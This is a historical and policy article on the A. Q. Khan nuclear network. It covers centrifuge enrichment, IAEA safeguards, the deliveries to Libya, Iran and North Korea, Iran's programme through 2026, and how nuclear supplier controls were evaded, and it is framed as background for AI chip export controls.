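# The A. Q. Khan nuclear network, the failure of supplier controls, and what they imply for denying AI capabilities to other states

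## Background: uranium enrichment, the rules against its spread, and the network in outline

Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021) was a Pakistani metallurgist who built up his country's uranium-enrichment programme and then sold the technology abroad. From the mid-1980s to 2003 he led the Khan network, a group of Pakistani scientists and foreign engineers, brokers and workshops that supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The states that make enrichment equipment already had rules meant to prevent such sales. Under these supplier controls, a government licenses, refuses or tracks exports of a sensitive technology, expecting that a state that can neither make nor buy it will go without. The network evaded the controls for about two decades. The case is now relevant to the attempt by the United States and some of its allies to keep advanced AI chips from rivals.

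### Why a weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Very few materials sustain this reaction fast enough to explode. One is uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium; nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to a few per cent, while weapons programmes aim for around 90 per cent. Inspectors class uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as highly enriched. The other main weapon material is plutonium, which reactors make from some of the uranium-238 in their fuel. Chemists can then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel.

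The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear programmes. It uses 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, as a rough threshold called a "significant quantity". Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, define this as the amount at which one cannot rule out that a state could make one weapon. The figure allows for material lost in processing, so it is larger than the amount inside a bomb.

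Uranium is fairly easy to get. Libya bought 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report on the Libyan programme. That was enough for well over a hundred weapons, by the agency's estimate of ten tonnes of natural uranium per weapon. The concentrate was still in storage when the IAEA wrote its report. Libya lacked a working way to turn it into explosive material, and Khan was selling one.

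### Centrifuges and cascades

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to use the small difference in their weight to separate them. In a gas centrifuge, uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when heated, enters a cylinder spinning at very high speed. La Radioactivité's *A separation process economical in energy, but proliferating*, a French explanatory page, describes how the heavier molecules move towards the wall while the lighter ones tend to stay nearer the axis, and how the plant then pumps out the two portions separately and sends them on to other machines.

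Each pass through a centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, and no single centrifuge can enrich enough material even to the level of reactor fuel, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Gas Centrifuge Technology* points out. Engineers therefore connect centrifuges into cascades, placing machines one after another to raise the concentration and side by side to raise the quantity, so a useful plant needs hundreds or thousands of them.

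The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for weapons, depending on how the operator connects them, so it is hard to disprove a buyer's civil explanation from the machines alone. Centrifuges also use much less electricity and need less heavy equipment than gaseous diffusion, the earlier method, so a centrifuge plant is easier to hide. It is still expensive and difficult to build, and Khan's customers were paying for help in overcoming those difficulties. World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a page from the industry's trade body, describes the business as capital intensive, with significant barriers to entry.

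The network sold two types of centrifuge, the P-1 and the P-2, which were the first two that Pakistan used in large numbers. IAEA reports on Libya call them L-1 and L-2. The P-1 has an aluminium rotor, the part that spins. The P-2 has a rotor of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, and can spin about twice as fast, according to *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer 2005, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace). A faster rotor separates more uranium per machine.

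A P-2 centrifuge produces roughly twice as much weapons-grade uranium as a P-1, judging by two estimates in a 2005 article by Albright and Hinderstein, analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security. *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* estimates that 500 P-1s, the number Iran received in the mid-1990s, would produce about a quarter of a bomb's worth a year, and that the 10,000 P-2s Libya ordered would have produced enough for roughly ten bombs a year. One bomb a year therefore takes about 2,000 P-1s or 1,000 P-2s if the plant runs as intended, which a new operator's plant seldom does. With P-2s, a state has to build and conceal a plant only about half the size. But the P-2 is harder to make, and a South African firm in the network tried to produce the steel rotors and failed.

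Both designs came from Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. Khan had worked for a subcontractor of its Dutch partner. Sources disagree about the origin of the older one, the P-1. Laufer traces it to a German design, while *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) reports that inspectors who first saw Iran's centrifuges in February 2003 recognised them as a modified Dutch design.

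### The treaty and what inspectors looked at

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and not to seek or receive help in making them. In return, they keep the right to civil nuclear technology, and the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and not to transfer weapons to others. Those five are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

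The NPT allows members to build centrifuge plants, provided that they declare them and accept inspection. Pakistan never joined, so its own enrichment programme did not violate the treaty. The IAEA still inspects only particular items there, as it does in India and Israel, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Iran, Libya and North Korea had all joined, so secretly buying centrifuges for a weapons programme violated their obligations.

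The IAEA checks the promises of the non-nuclear states through safeguards, a system of inspections and accounting meant to verify that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Before the NPT, safeguards covered only specified items, such as an imported reactor and its fuel. The treaty required wider coverage, and in 1970 and 1971 a committee of nearly 50 states met 82 times to draft a model agreement that extended safeguards to all nuclear material in peaceful use in a member state. The state declared its facilities and stocks and kept accounts of them. Inspectors measured and sampled the material, and used seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They aimed to detect the loss of one significant quantity before a state could turn it into a weapon, which meant within a month for separated highly enriched uranium and within a year for low-enriched uranium.

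A government that wanted to cheat could leave its declared sites alone and build a second programme elsewhere. The agency knew this but did not look for such programmes, and Carlson and colleagues explain why. Inspectors of the time had no methods for detecting a programme with no links to declared sites, and the agency judged that governments would never accept "inspectors roaming around in sovereign States". It also assumed that a country whose intelligence services found something would pass the information on. That last assumption was optimistic, since IAEA Bulletin (1997) reports that the agency's use of information from anyone other than the inspected state was politically very sensitive, and that some governments objected to what they called "fishing expeditions".

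Laura Rockwood, a lawyer at the IAEA from 1985 to 2013, argues in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the rules themselves did not impose this limit. The drafters of the model agreement considered a proposal to confine inspection to material that the state had reported, and rejected it. She says the agency always had the authority to check whether a declaration was complete, but in practice concentrated on declared material at declared facilities for its first twenty years of inspections under the NPT. The text she cites supports her, although some governments still dispute the point.

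The weakness became clear after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors with new powers from the UN Security Council found that Iraq, an NPT member with a full safeguards agreement, had been working on enrichment and a weapon design. Part of this covert programme was close to the sites that inspectors had been visiting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's report to the US Congress, *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). The agency began to look for undeclared activity only after that discovery. By then, Khan had been offering centrifuges to other governments for several years.

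Safeguards apply to nuclear material, and centrifuge parts contain none, which left another gap for sellers of enrichment equipment. Carlson and colleagues suppose that the treaty's drafters chose material because it was what the agency could verify at the time. A state still had to give the agency design information about a new enrichment plant, but Libya failed to do so for its pilot facility, and an inspector who did not know about the plant had no reason to ask. Libya says it tested its centrifuges without uranium. It was left to export officials and intelligence services to notice purchases of centrifuge parts.

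### A short chronology

Khan set up his network in the 1970s to buy foreign centrifuge parts and materials, mostly from Europe, because Pakistan's industry was too weak to build the machines without them. The same contacts and front companies could also send goods to other countries. When Pakistan moved on to the P-2 centrifuge, it had P-1 machines and parts to spare, and these made up much of what the network sold early on.

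Most of the dates below come from Laufer. The IAEA report on Libya is the source for the January 1984 meeting, and The Dispatch's *The Lasting Legacy of A.Q. Khan* (2021) is the source for the date of Khan's death.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1975 | Khan leaves the Netherlands for Pakistan with copied centrifuge blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 supplier companies. |
| July 1976 | Khan founds the enrichment laboratory at Kahuta, which the government later names after him. |
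| April 1978 | Pakistan enriches uranium at Kahuta for the first time. |
| January 1984 | Khan offers centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official, and Libya declines. |
| Mid-1980s | Khan reportedly starts to order twice as many components as Pakistan's own programme needs. |
| 1987 | Iran becomes the network's first major customer. |
| 1997 | Libya receives its first complete centrifuges, and transfers to North Korea may begin at about this time. |
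| March 2001 | President Pervez Musharraf's government forces Khan into retirement. |
| October 2003 | American, British, German and Italian authorities seize centrifuge parts bound for Libya aboard the ship *BBC China*. |
| December 2003 | Libya renounces its nuclear weapons programme. |
| 4 February 2004 | Khan confesses on Pakistani television and soon afterwards receives a pardon from Musharraf. |
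| 10 October 2021 | Khan dies of complications from COVID-19. |

The turn from buying to selling is hard to date. Laufer places it in the mid-1980s because of the reported over-ordering, but the offer to Libya in January 1984 shows that Khan was already willing to sell, perhaps before he had much surplus. The North Korean dates are even less certain because neither government has given a full account.

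### What made the network hard to stop

Three features explain much of the network's success and eventual collapse: its production was spread over many countries, it depended on a few experts, and it was detected very late.

For Libya's large order, the network used firms in many countries to make or ship parts and equipment. The IAEA names thirteen of these countries, including Malaysia, South Africa, Switzerland and Japan. Many of the manufacturers did not know what they were contributing to. An export official in any one of these countries would have seen a modest shipment of metal parts for a buyer in Dubai, with matching paperwork.

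The knowledge was far more concentrated than the manufacturing. The IAEA found that Libya's centrifuge know-how came from a single source, while intermediaries coordinated the deliveries and subcontracted the manufacturing. Workshops were easier to replace than the people who understood the whole machine. Libya's record suggests that drawings and parts are of limited use to a state that lacks such people. A foreign expert worked there from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing a centrifuge that ran.

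American and other intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s, but as a buyer for Pakistan. By Laufer's account they completely missed his shift to exporting, and Albright and Hinderstein date the first Western suspicions of help to Iran to the early 1990s, several years after the first deal. International inspectors were further behind. Libya's undeclared imports and experiments went on from the early 1980s until the end of 2003, and the IAEA learned only in early 2007, from former members of the network, that Libya had begun dealing with the network before 1995.

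## What Iran, Libya and North Korea bought, and what they could do with it

Accounts of the Khan network often confuse what its members offered with what they delivered and what the buyer could then do. An offer shows only that someone was willing to sell, while a delivery means the buyer received drawings or hardware. A state has a working capability only when its engineers can feed uranium gas through linked centrifuges and keep the machines running for months. Libya received large deliveries but never reached that point. Iran reached it almost twenty years after its first purchase. North Korea also reached it, but how much Khan contributed is much harder to establish.

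### Offers that led to no sale

The best-documented offer that came to nothing was made to Iraq. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a middleman told Iraqi intelligence officers that Khan was ready to help Iraq enrich uranium and build a bomb. The middleman promised designs and said materials could come from Western Europe through a company in Dubai. Iraqi officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample, and the Gulf War then ended the exchange. UN inspectors learned of the offer in 1995, when they found an Iraqi memorandum about it among papers from a farm belonging to Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes. The memorandum records what a middleman said, so it is weaker evidence of Khan's own intentions than the account of the Libyan official who met him in person in 1984.

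The evidence that the network approached Syria is a remark by its president, Bashar al-Assad, who told an Austrian newspaper in 2007 that he had received a letter in Khan's name in 2001 and had turned it down because he could not rule out an Israeli trap. The Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in September 2007 is not evidence of a centrifuge sale, because it was of a type suited to making plutonium and American officials said North Koreans had helped build it. Analysts also list Egypt among the states the network approached, on even thinner evidence. Nobody has published the terms of an offer to Egypt, or evidence of a delivery to either country.

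### Libya: deliveries without a working plant

Libya's record is the fullest of any customer because the government opened its programme to inspectors in December 2003. The IAEA compared Libya's account with shipping papers, payment records, samples and interviews with members of the network. It found the account of the later deliveries consistent with its own evidence, but described the account of the 1989 to 1991 deal only as "not inconsistent", a phrase it uses when it has too little information to confirm a statement but no credible evidence against it. Most of the entries below come from the IAEA's 2008 report.

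| Years | Offer or order | What arrived | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Khan offers centrifuge technology, and Libya declines | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1989–1991 | Libya agrees to buy L-1 technology | Some drawings and components in January 1991, but no complete machine | Nothing |
| 1995–1997 | Libya renews contact and seeks the L-2 | 20 assembled L-1 machines and components for 200 more, in 1997 | A single L-1 in a test by October 2000; three small cascades still incomplete in April 2002 |
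| 2000–2001 | Libya seeks 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride | About 2 tonnes | Libya says it put none into a centrifuge |
| 2000–2003 | Libya orders 5,000 L-2 machines, then 10,000 | Two L-2 machines in September 2000; many components from December 2002, but no rotating parts | Nothing |
| 2001–2002 | Terms unknown | Documents on weapon design and manufacture | The IAEA found no sign of weapon work |

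Libya's deal of 1989 to 1991 collapsed for reasons that had little to do with controls on centrifuges. Libyan officials thought they had overpaid for Khan's information, and in February 1991 they set up a committee to study the drawings. In 1992 the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya over its suspected part in the bombing of airliners, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. The network then sold it to Iran. According to the IAEA's November 2007 report on Iran, Libya had first ordered most of the goods that Iran received between 1994 and 1996.

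The IAEA has given different dates for Libya's first successful test of an L-1 centrifuge. In mid-2004 it reported two successful high-speed tests between May and December 2002, but its later report dates the first success to October 2000 or earlier. Even on the earlier date, Libya took about three years from receiving its first assembled machines in 1997 to spinning one without uranium. The main obstacle was a shortage of people who had done the work before.

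The L-2 order was far larger but gave Libya even less capability, because it arrived without the rotating parts that separate the isotopes. Inspectors who examined the L-2 components in January 2004 found them boxed and unopened. The network had also prepared supporting equipment in another African country for all 10,000 machines. Libyan engineers went there to study it, but Libya changed its policy before the network could ship it.

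Libya's programme ended quickly. Between late January and early March 2004, Libya sent its centrifuges, their components and related sensitive equipment to the United States. That March, it also reported the arrival of another container of L-2 components, which the authorities who seized the cargo of the *BBC China* had missed. The IAEA's governing board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement, but reported the matter to the Security Council for information only, because Libya was cooperating. By 2008 the agency considered its questions settled, and Libya has had no known enrichment programme since.

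### How much the Libyan machines could have produced

Albright and Hinderstein estimate that 500 P-1s could produce a quarter of a bomb's worth of enriched uranium a year. At that rate, making one bomb's worth in a year would take 2,000 machines. Libya had 20 assembled L-1s and components for 200 more, or 220 machines at most, which would have needed about nine years per bomb if all of them had run.

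That condition is generous, because Pakistan, the source of the L-1 machines, supplied most of the components for the additional 200 but not their aluminium rotors or magnets. Libya depended on other suppliers for these parts, which matter most. The IAEA later found L-1 rotor cylinders in shipments from a second country but did not say how many. Libya began to install cascades with places for 9, 19 and 64 machines, or 92 in all. The same calculation applies to each case, with Albright and Hinderstein's figure of ten bombs a year from 10,000 P-2s used for the larger order.

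| Machines, if all ran as intended | Bombs' worth a year | Time per bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 20 L-1 (delivered assembled) | 0.01 | 100 years |
| 92 L-1 (the three cascades begun) | about 0.05 | about 22 years |
| 220 L-1 (everything delivered) | 0.11 | about 9 years |
| 5,000 L-2 (first order) | 5 | about 10 weeks |
| 10,000 L-2 (final order) | 10 | about 5 weeks |

The L-1s were equipment to learn on, and the threat came from the L-2 order, whose planned output was about ninety times as large. These figures treat output as proportional to the number of machines, which is roughly true of cascades that run well. A new operator would have produced less than the figure in every row.

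Libya was further from a bomb than its centrifuge count suggests, because it had little uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Its 2 tonnes of the gas contained about 1.35 tonnes of uranium. By the IAEA's yardstick of ten tonnes of natural uranium per weapon, that is enough for about a seventh of a bomb, and a plant of 10,000 L-2s running at full output would have used it up in five days. Even the 20 tonnes that Libya first discussed with the network would have been enough for little more than one weapon. Libya had plenty of uranium concentrate in store but could not turn it into hexafluoride. It had ordered a conversion plant in the 1980s, but the part that would have made the gas never arrived.

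### The weapon documents and where they came from

In late 2001 or early 2002 the network gave Libya documents on the design and manufacture of a nuclear weapon. Libyan officials told the IAEA that they had done nothing with the documents and had not even assessed whether they were genuine. The agency called this surprising in 2004, given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment. Inspectors then visited military workshops, universities and missile plants, and concluded that Libya could not have designed or made the components of a weapon and had not tried to.

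The IAEA's reports do not name the country where the design originated. The 2008 report says only that the agency, with help from the Pakistani authorities, had established the likely origin and route of most of the information. The attribution to China comes from officials and experts who spoke to the press. In February 2004 the *Washington Post* reported that some of the papers were in Chinese and that the design was for a Chinese warhead of the 1960s. American intelligence officials had long believed that China gave Pakistan such a design in the early 1980s, and Khan later wrote that it had done so. The Chinese government has not confirmed this. The design most likely went from China to Pakistan's weapons programme, then through Khan's circle to Tripoli, though the public evidence for the first step is weaker than for the last.

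Iran also had a 15-page document on turning uranium hexafluoride into metal and casting it in a shape used in weapons. Iranian officials said the network had included it with the centrifuge papers in 1987, although they had not asked for it. The IAEA sent a copy to Pakistan, the supposed country of origin. At the end of 2007, the agency had seen no sign that Iran had carried out the procedure.

Some members of the network held weapon documents more recent than the one in Iran, and much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form. The IAEA could account for Libya's crates by counting them and matching them with shipping papers, but it had no comparable way to check copies of a file. When Libyan officials said they had received no weapon information electronically, the agency replied that this was practically impossible to prove or disprove. Nobody has established publicly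 whether another customer received the design that Libya did.

### Iran: from two dismantled machines to Natanz

Iran turned to the network after other suppliers had failed to provide what it wanted. Before the 1979 revolution, its atomic energy organisation signed contracts worth around $10 billion with French, German, British and American companies, but these went unfulfilled after the revolution. In the mid-1980s Iranian officials tried to revive the programme with help from several countries, including Argentina, India and the Soviet Union. They obtained a uranium conversion process from China but no other fuel-cycle technology, and by their own account they then decided to buy enrichment technology on the black market. The head of the atomic energy organisation wrote to the prime minister on 28 February 1987 asking for strict confidentiality, and the prime minister approved within a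 week.

The offer of that year survives as a single handwritten page. According to the IAEA (2006), it listed a dismantled centrifuge with drawings and specifications, drawings and calculations for a "complete plant", and materials for 2,000 machines. By the estimate used above, 2,000 P-1s would yield about one bomb a year, so the network was offering a militarily significant plant from the start. Iran took much less. According to an earlier IAEA report (2005), Iran said it received some components of one or two dismantled centrifuges, with supporting drawings, and bought several other items on the list directly from other suppliers.

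For the next six years Iran put three researchers on the project and, it says, did not ask the network for help. The second purchase began in 1993. Iranian officials said that the network had approached an Iranian company, but the IAEA could not confirm who had made the first approach. Between 1994 and 1996 Iran received goods originally meant for Libya. Albright and Hinderstein counted about 500 P-1 centrifuges among them, largely as components. Because the quality was poor, members of the network compensated Iran by giving its representatives a full set of general P-2 drawings at a meeting in Dubai in 1996.

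Iran still struggled to make parts and build reliable machines. Its engineers took technical questions to the network during the 1990s, and Iran says it tested P-1s successfully only at the end of the decade. It then bought vacuum equipment, high-strength aluminium and maraging steel abroad, had Iranian workshops make components, most of them under military-owned companies, and chose a site at Natanz for its plant. In November 2007 IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran had installed 2,952 centrifuges there, in 18 cascades of 164, and had fed uranium into all the cascades. Iran had bought only about a sixth as many centrifuges. The machines ran below the expected rate, and the highest enrichment the agency had measured was 4 per cent. If they had run as intended and been reconfigured to make weapons-grade uranium, they could have produced enough for about one and a half bombs a year.

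Iran was slower to use the P-2 drawings. Iranian officials say that nobody worked on them until 2002, because the country could not yet manufacture the design, and the IAEA found no credible evidence that Iran had bought P-2 machines or components in the meantime. The contractor who began work in 2002 built a modified version with composite rotors. He found most of what he needed inside Iran, but not bearings, oils or magnets, and foreign suppliers cancelled his orders for tens of thousands of magnets.

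### Could Iran have enriched uranium without the network?

Some accounts treat the network as indispensable, and much of the Iranian record supports them. Iran had looked elsewhere first and found no other seller of enrichment technology. The centrifuges that filled Natanz were of the type Khan sold, and Iran's engineers relied on the sellers for technical answers. Between 1975 and 1998, Iran had contracts for laser enrichment, an alternative method, with companies or institutes from the United States, Germany, China and Russia, but none led to a production plant.

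Other facts count against the claim. Iraq was testing a centrifuge by 1990 without Khan, with help from German engineers who sold their knowledge privately, so a determined government had at least one other way to get the technology. Iran also did much of the work itself. It had P-1 drawings from 1987 but needed more than ten years to produce a reliable machine, which suggests that its own engineering was the slow part, though bad components from the network may also have delayed it. By 2002 its industry could supply most of the materials for a more advanced design.

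It is hard to see how Iran would have had nearly 3,000 working centrifuges in 2007 without the network's proven design to copy and real components to compare with its own. But given its money, engineers and persistence, Iran would probably have built some by 2025 without that help. The network probably saved Iran years, but nobody can give a well-founded estimate of how many, because there is no record of Iran seriously trying to develop centrifuges alone. In 2004 the IAEA described the network as of "decisive importance" to Libya's programme. Libya's record supports that judgement, but the same judgement about Iran would need a time limit.

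### Iran's programme since 2007

Iran continued its enrichment programme after the IAEA's governors reported it to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered it to halt enrichment and imposed sanctions when it refused. A 2015 agreement with six powers limited the programme and suspended the sanctions. After the United States left that agreement in 2018, Iran went past its limits, installed more advanced centrifuges of its own design and, from 2021, enriched uranium to 60 per cent. The government has always described the programme as peaceful. According to *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press report of November 2025 carried by Castanet, the IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003.

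On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations over undeclared material and activities. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck three of them. The IAEA estimates that when the attacks began Iran held 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent. Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) reports that, by the agency's yardstick, the 440.9 kg would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The attacks destroyed one of the three enrichment plants then operating and at least badly damaged the other two.

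The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026. A few days later, satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz. The fighting eased in April but has not ended. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that in the week of 18 November the United States struck an Iranian missile site and Iran launched drones at Bahrain.

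What Iran can do now is uncertain. Inspectors have not visited any of the bombed plants since June 2025, and in 2026 they have visited only the Bushehr power reactor. Iranian officials have said that damage to the plants has stopped enrichment, but Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium probably survived the 2025 strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that he saw no sign of attempts to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, shortly before the first attacks. The IAEA has never inspected it and does not know exactly where it is. The agency also lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, so it cannot say how many machines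 Iran has.

On 9 September 2026, in the dispute over access, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China voted against and can veto any action by the Council, so the Arms Control Association thinks a response unlikely (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In a report circulated on 13 November, Grossi wrote that he could not conclude that Iran had diverted none of its declared material (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, 2026). Iran, Russia and China answered in a joint statement that full inspections could resume only once the attacks and threats had stopped (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026).

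Iran's ability to enrich uranium now depends little on what Khan sold. The bombing destroyed buildings and machines, but it did not remove the experience Iran's engineers have gained from making centrifuges domestically for more than twenty years. How soon they could enrich again depends mostly on the surviving uranium, the remaining centrifuges, which nobody outside Iran can count, and whether a new plant could escape detection and attack.

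### North Korea: a sale without a shipping record

No inspector has traced North Korea's purchases, so the case for a sale rests largely on statements by officials of other governments. *Pakistan Aided Iran With Centrifuge Technology* (Kerr, 2004) quotes two American statements from February 2004. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, said that the network had been offering its products to countries like North Korea and Iran. Six days later, President George W. Bush said that Khan and his associates had provided Iran, Libya and North Korea with designs for older and newer centrifuges, with components, and in some cases with complete machines. He spoke of the three countries together, so his statement doesn't show which of them received complete machines.

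Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, was more specific in his 2006 memoir, writing that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges. Musharraf was well placed to know because his investigators had questioned Khan, though he also had reasons to present the sales as one man's doing. If the number is right, these machines were samples, since even 24 P-2s would need about 40 years to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

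The evidence that North Korea could enrich uranium is better than the evidence for the sale. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, a hall at Yongbyon that they said held 2,000 centrifuges producing reactor fuel. Hecker could not confirm that the machines were running. He judged that they were probably of the P-2 type, and that a plant of that size could make up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium a year if its operators rearranged it. The link to Khan is a reasonable inference from the reported samples and the apparent type of machine, but it does not explain how North Korea got from two dozen machines to 2,000, or how much of that work relied on other foreign suppliers.

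The plutonium for North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, came from the country's own reactor at Yongbyon, not from Khan. Enrichment gave it a second source of bomb material that is easier to hide. State media published photographs of Kim Jong Un among rows of centrifuges in September 2024. A year later South Korea's unification minister said that North Korea was running centrifuges at four sites and might hold as much as 2,000 kg of highly enriched uranium. That would be 80 of the IAEA's significant quantities. Several independent estimates are lower, and no inspector has been in the country since 2009 to check.

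### The disputed case of India

Joshua Pollack, an American analyst, argued in a 2012 article that India had been the network's fourth customer. The claim is surprising because Khan had built his career on matching India's bomb. Pollack pointed to similarities between Indian centrifuges and a type used in Pakistan, and to middlemen who had dealt with both countries. The IAEA has never reported such a sale, and both facts have other explanations. India and Pakistan could each have drawn on the same European designs, and a broker who supplied Khan could have sold to India without Khan's knowledge. The evidence that North Korea was a customer also rests partly on similar centrifuges, but a president of Pakistan has acknowledged that transfer. No comparable admission exists for India, and the claim remains possible but unproven.

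## Supplier controls: what they assumed and how the network evaded them

Iran turned to the Khan network after failing to buy enrichment technology elsewhere. It failed partly because the main supplier states had agreed on rules for selling that technology. Supplier controls apply before a sensitive good leaves the seller's territory, while safeguards apply inside the buying state. Interdiction means seizing goods in transit, such as the centrifuge parts aboard the *BBC China*. Sanctions cut off trade with a state or company as a penalty or as pressure, whether or not the goods have a nuclear use. The UN embargo that left Libya's first centrifuge order in storage in Dubai was a sanction, so it is weak evidence about export licensing. Supplier controls require the most foresight, because an official has to recognise a dangerous sale from the paperwork, often years before anyone can see what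 the buyer is building.

### The rules before 2004

Supplier controls grew out of one paragraph of the NPT. Members may supply a non-nuclear state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing it, only if the material comes under IAEA safeguards. The paragraph does not forbid sales or list the equipment. Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, argues that it therefore put the burden of preventing proliferation on safeguards rather than export controls.

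In 1971 a small group of supplier states that had joined the treaty formed the Zangger Committee to settle what the phrase covered. Its "trigger list", which the IAEA circulated in September 1974, names items whose export should trigger safeguards in the buying state. The original list included reactors, reprocessing plants and isotope separation plants, but not plants that turn uranium into hexafluoride, which the members added later.

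Seven supplier states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in response to India's 1974 nuclear explosion. According to the NSG, the explosion had shown that buyers could misuse nuclear technology sold for peaceful purposes. Two of the founders, France and Japan, had not yet joined the NPT. The group's guidelines, published in 1978, adopted the trigger list and asked buyers for assurances about use, safeguards and resale. The group also controls the technology needed to make or use a listed item. That would cover the centrifuge blueprints Khan took from the Netherlands, but he had left with them more than two years before the guidelines appeared. According to the NSG's *What are the NSG Guidelines?*, the members then did not meet regularly until 1991. Khan first sold to Iran in 1987, during that gap.

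Iraq's secret programme brought the Nuclear Suppliers Group's members back together. Iraq had concentrated on dual-use items, goods with both industrial and weapons uses, which the guidelines did not yet cover. The Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* explains that Iraq then used these goods to build items that were on the trigger list. In an example from Albright's *Preventing Illegal Exports* (2001), Iraq wanted parts for 50 trial centrifuges and gave drawings of individual components to four companies in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. It was buying machine tools from some of these companies and asked for the components as samples of what the tools could do.

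The members agreed in Warsaw in 1992 on a list of 67 categories of dual-use items, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. They also agreed to supply trigger-list items only to states that accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. By then the system had these parts, most of which Blackford describes.

| Instrument | Goods covered | Condition of export |
|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee trigger list (1974) | Nuclear material and equipment especially designed or prepared to make or process it | IAEA safeguards |
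| NSG guidelines, Part 1 (1978) | Trigger-list items and related technology | IAEA safeguards, from 1992 on all the buyer's nuclear material; from 1994 the supplier must also be satisfied that the sale will not contribute to proliferation |
| NSG guidelines, Part 2 (1992) | Dual-use items | The buyer states the use and location and promises not to misuse the item; the supplier sees no "unacceptable risk" of diversion |

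Neither group's rules are legally binding, and neither group can punish a member that ignores them. Each government writes the rules into its own law and decides its own cases. A company that wants to export a listed item applies for a licence and normally submits an end-use certificate, the buyer's written statement of who will use the item, where and for what. For dual-use items, the guidelines set no other concrete condition and left the rest to officials' judgement. Members told each other when they refused a licence, so that the buyer could not try the next country, but they did not routinely report the licences they granted. As of 2000, only the United States regularly checked what happened to licensed goods after delivery.

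This system depended on four assumptions: governments could list the sensitive goods in advance, the states able to make those goods were members, members enforced the rules at home, and the user named on the certificate was the real one.

### Goods that the lists missed

A complete centrifuge is easy to put on an export control list because its only purpose is separating isotopes. But it has about a hundred different components, and the metals and machine tools used to make them have many other uses. *Illicit Trafficking Challenges* (Russell and Boureston 2012), a study for the US Defense Department, describes how Pakistan's buyers took advantage of this by buying parts instead of whole assemblies, asking for samples that Pakistani engineers could copy, and buying raw materials and the machines to work them. Khan's network later used much the same methods to buy for its customers.

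Lists also need technical thresholds, since no government wants to license every aluminium tube. A buyer can evade a threshold by ordering material slightly below it. In 2003 a shipment of aluminium tubing for North Korea fell below the strength at which the NSG's dual-use list applied. German officials concluded that it was meant for centrifuge casings and stopped it anyway. They used a catch-all clause, which lets officials stop an unlisted good when they suspect a weapons use. The United States and many other countries had such powers before the NSG asked all its members to adopt them in 2004. A catch-all clause helps only if officials already suspect the buyer, so it depends on good intelligence.

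Some of the material the network used was too ordinary to be on any control list. Geoffrey Forden, a former UN weapons analyst, reports in the Arms Control Association's *Avoiding Enrichment* that Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), the Malaysian company whose parts were on the *BBC China*, made them from 300 tons of common, low-strength aluminium from Singapore.

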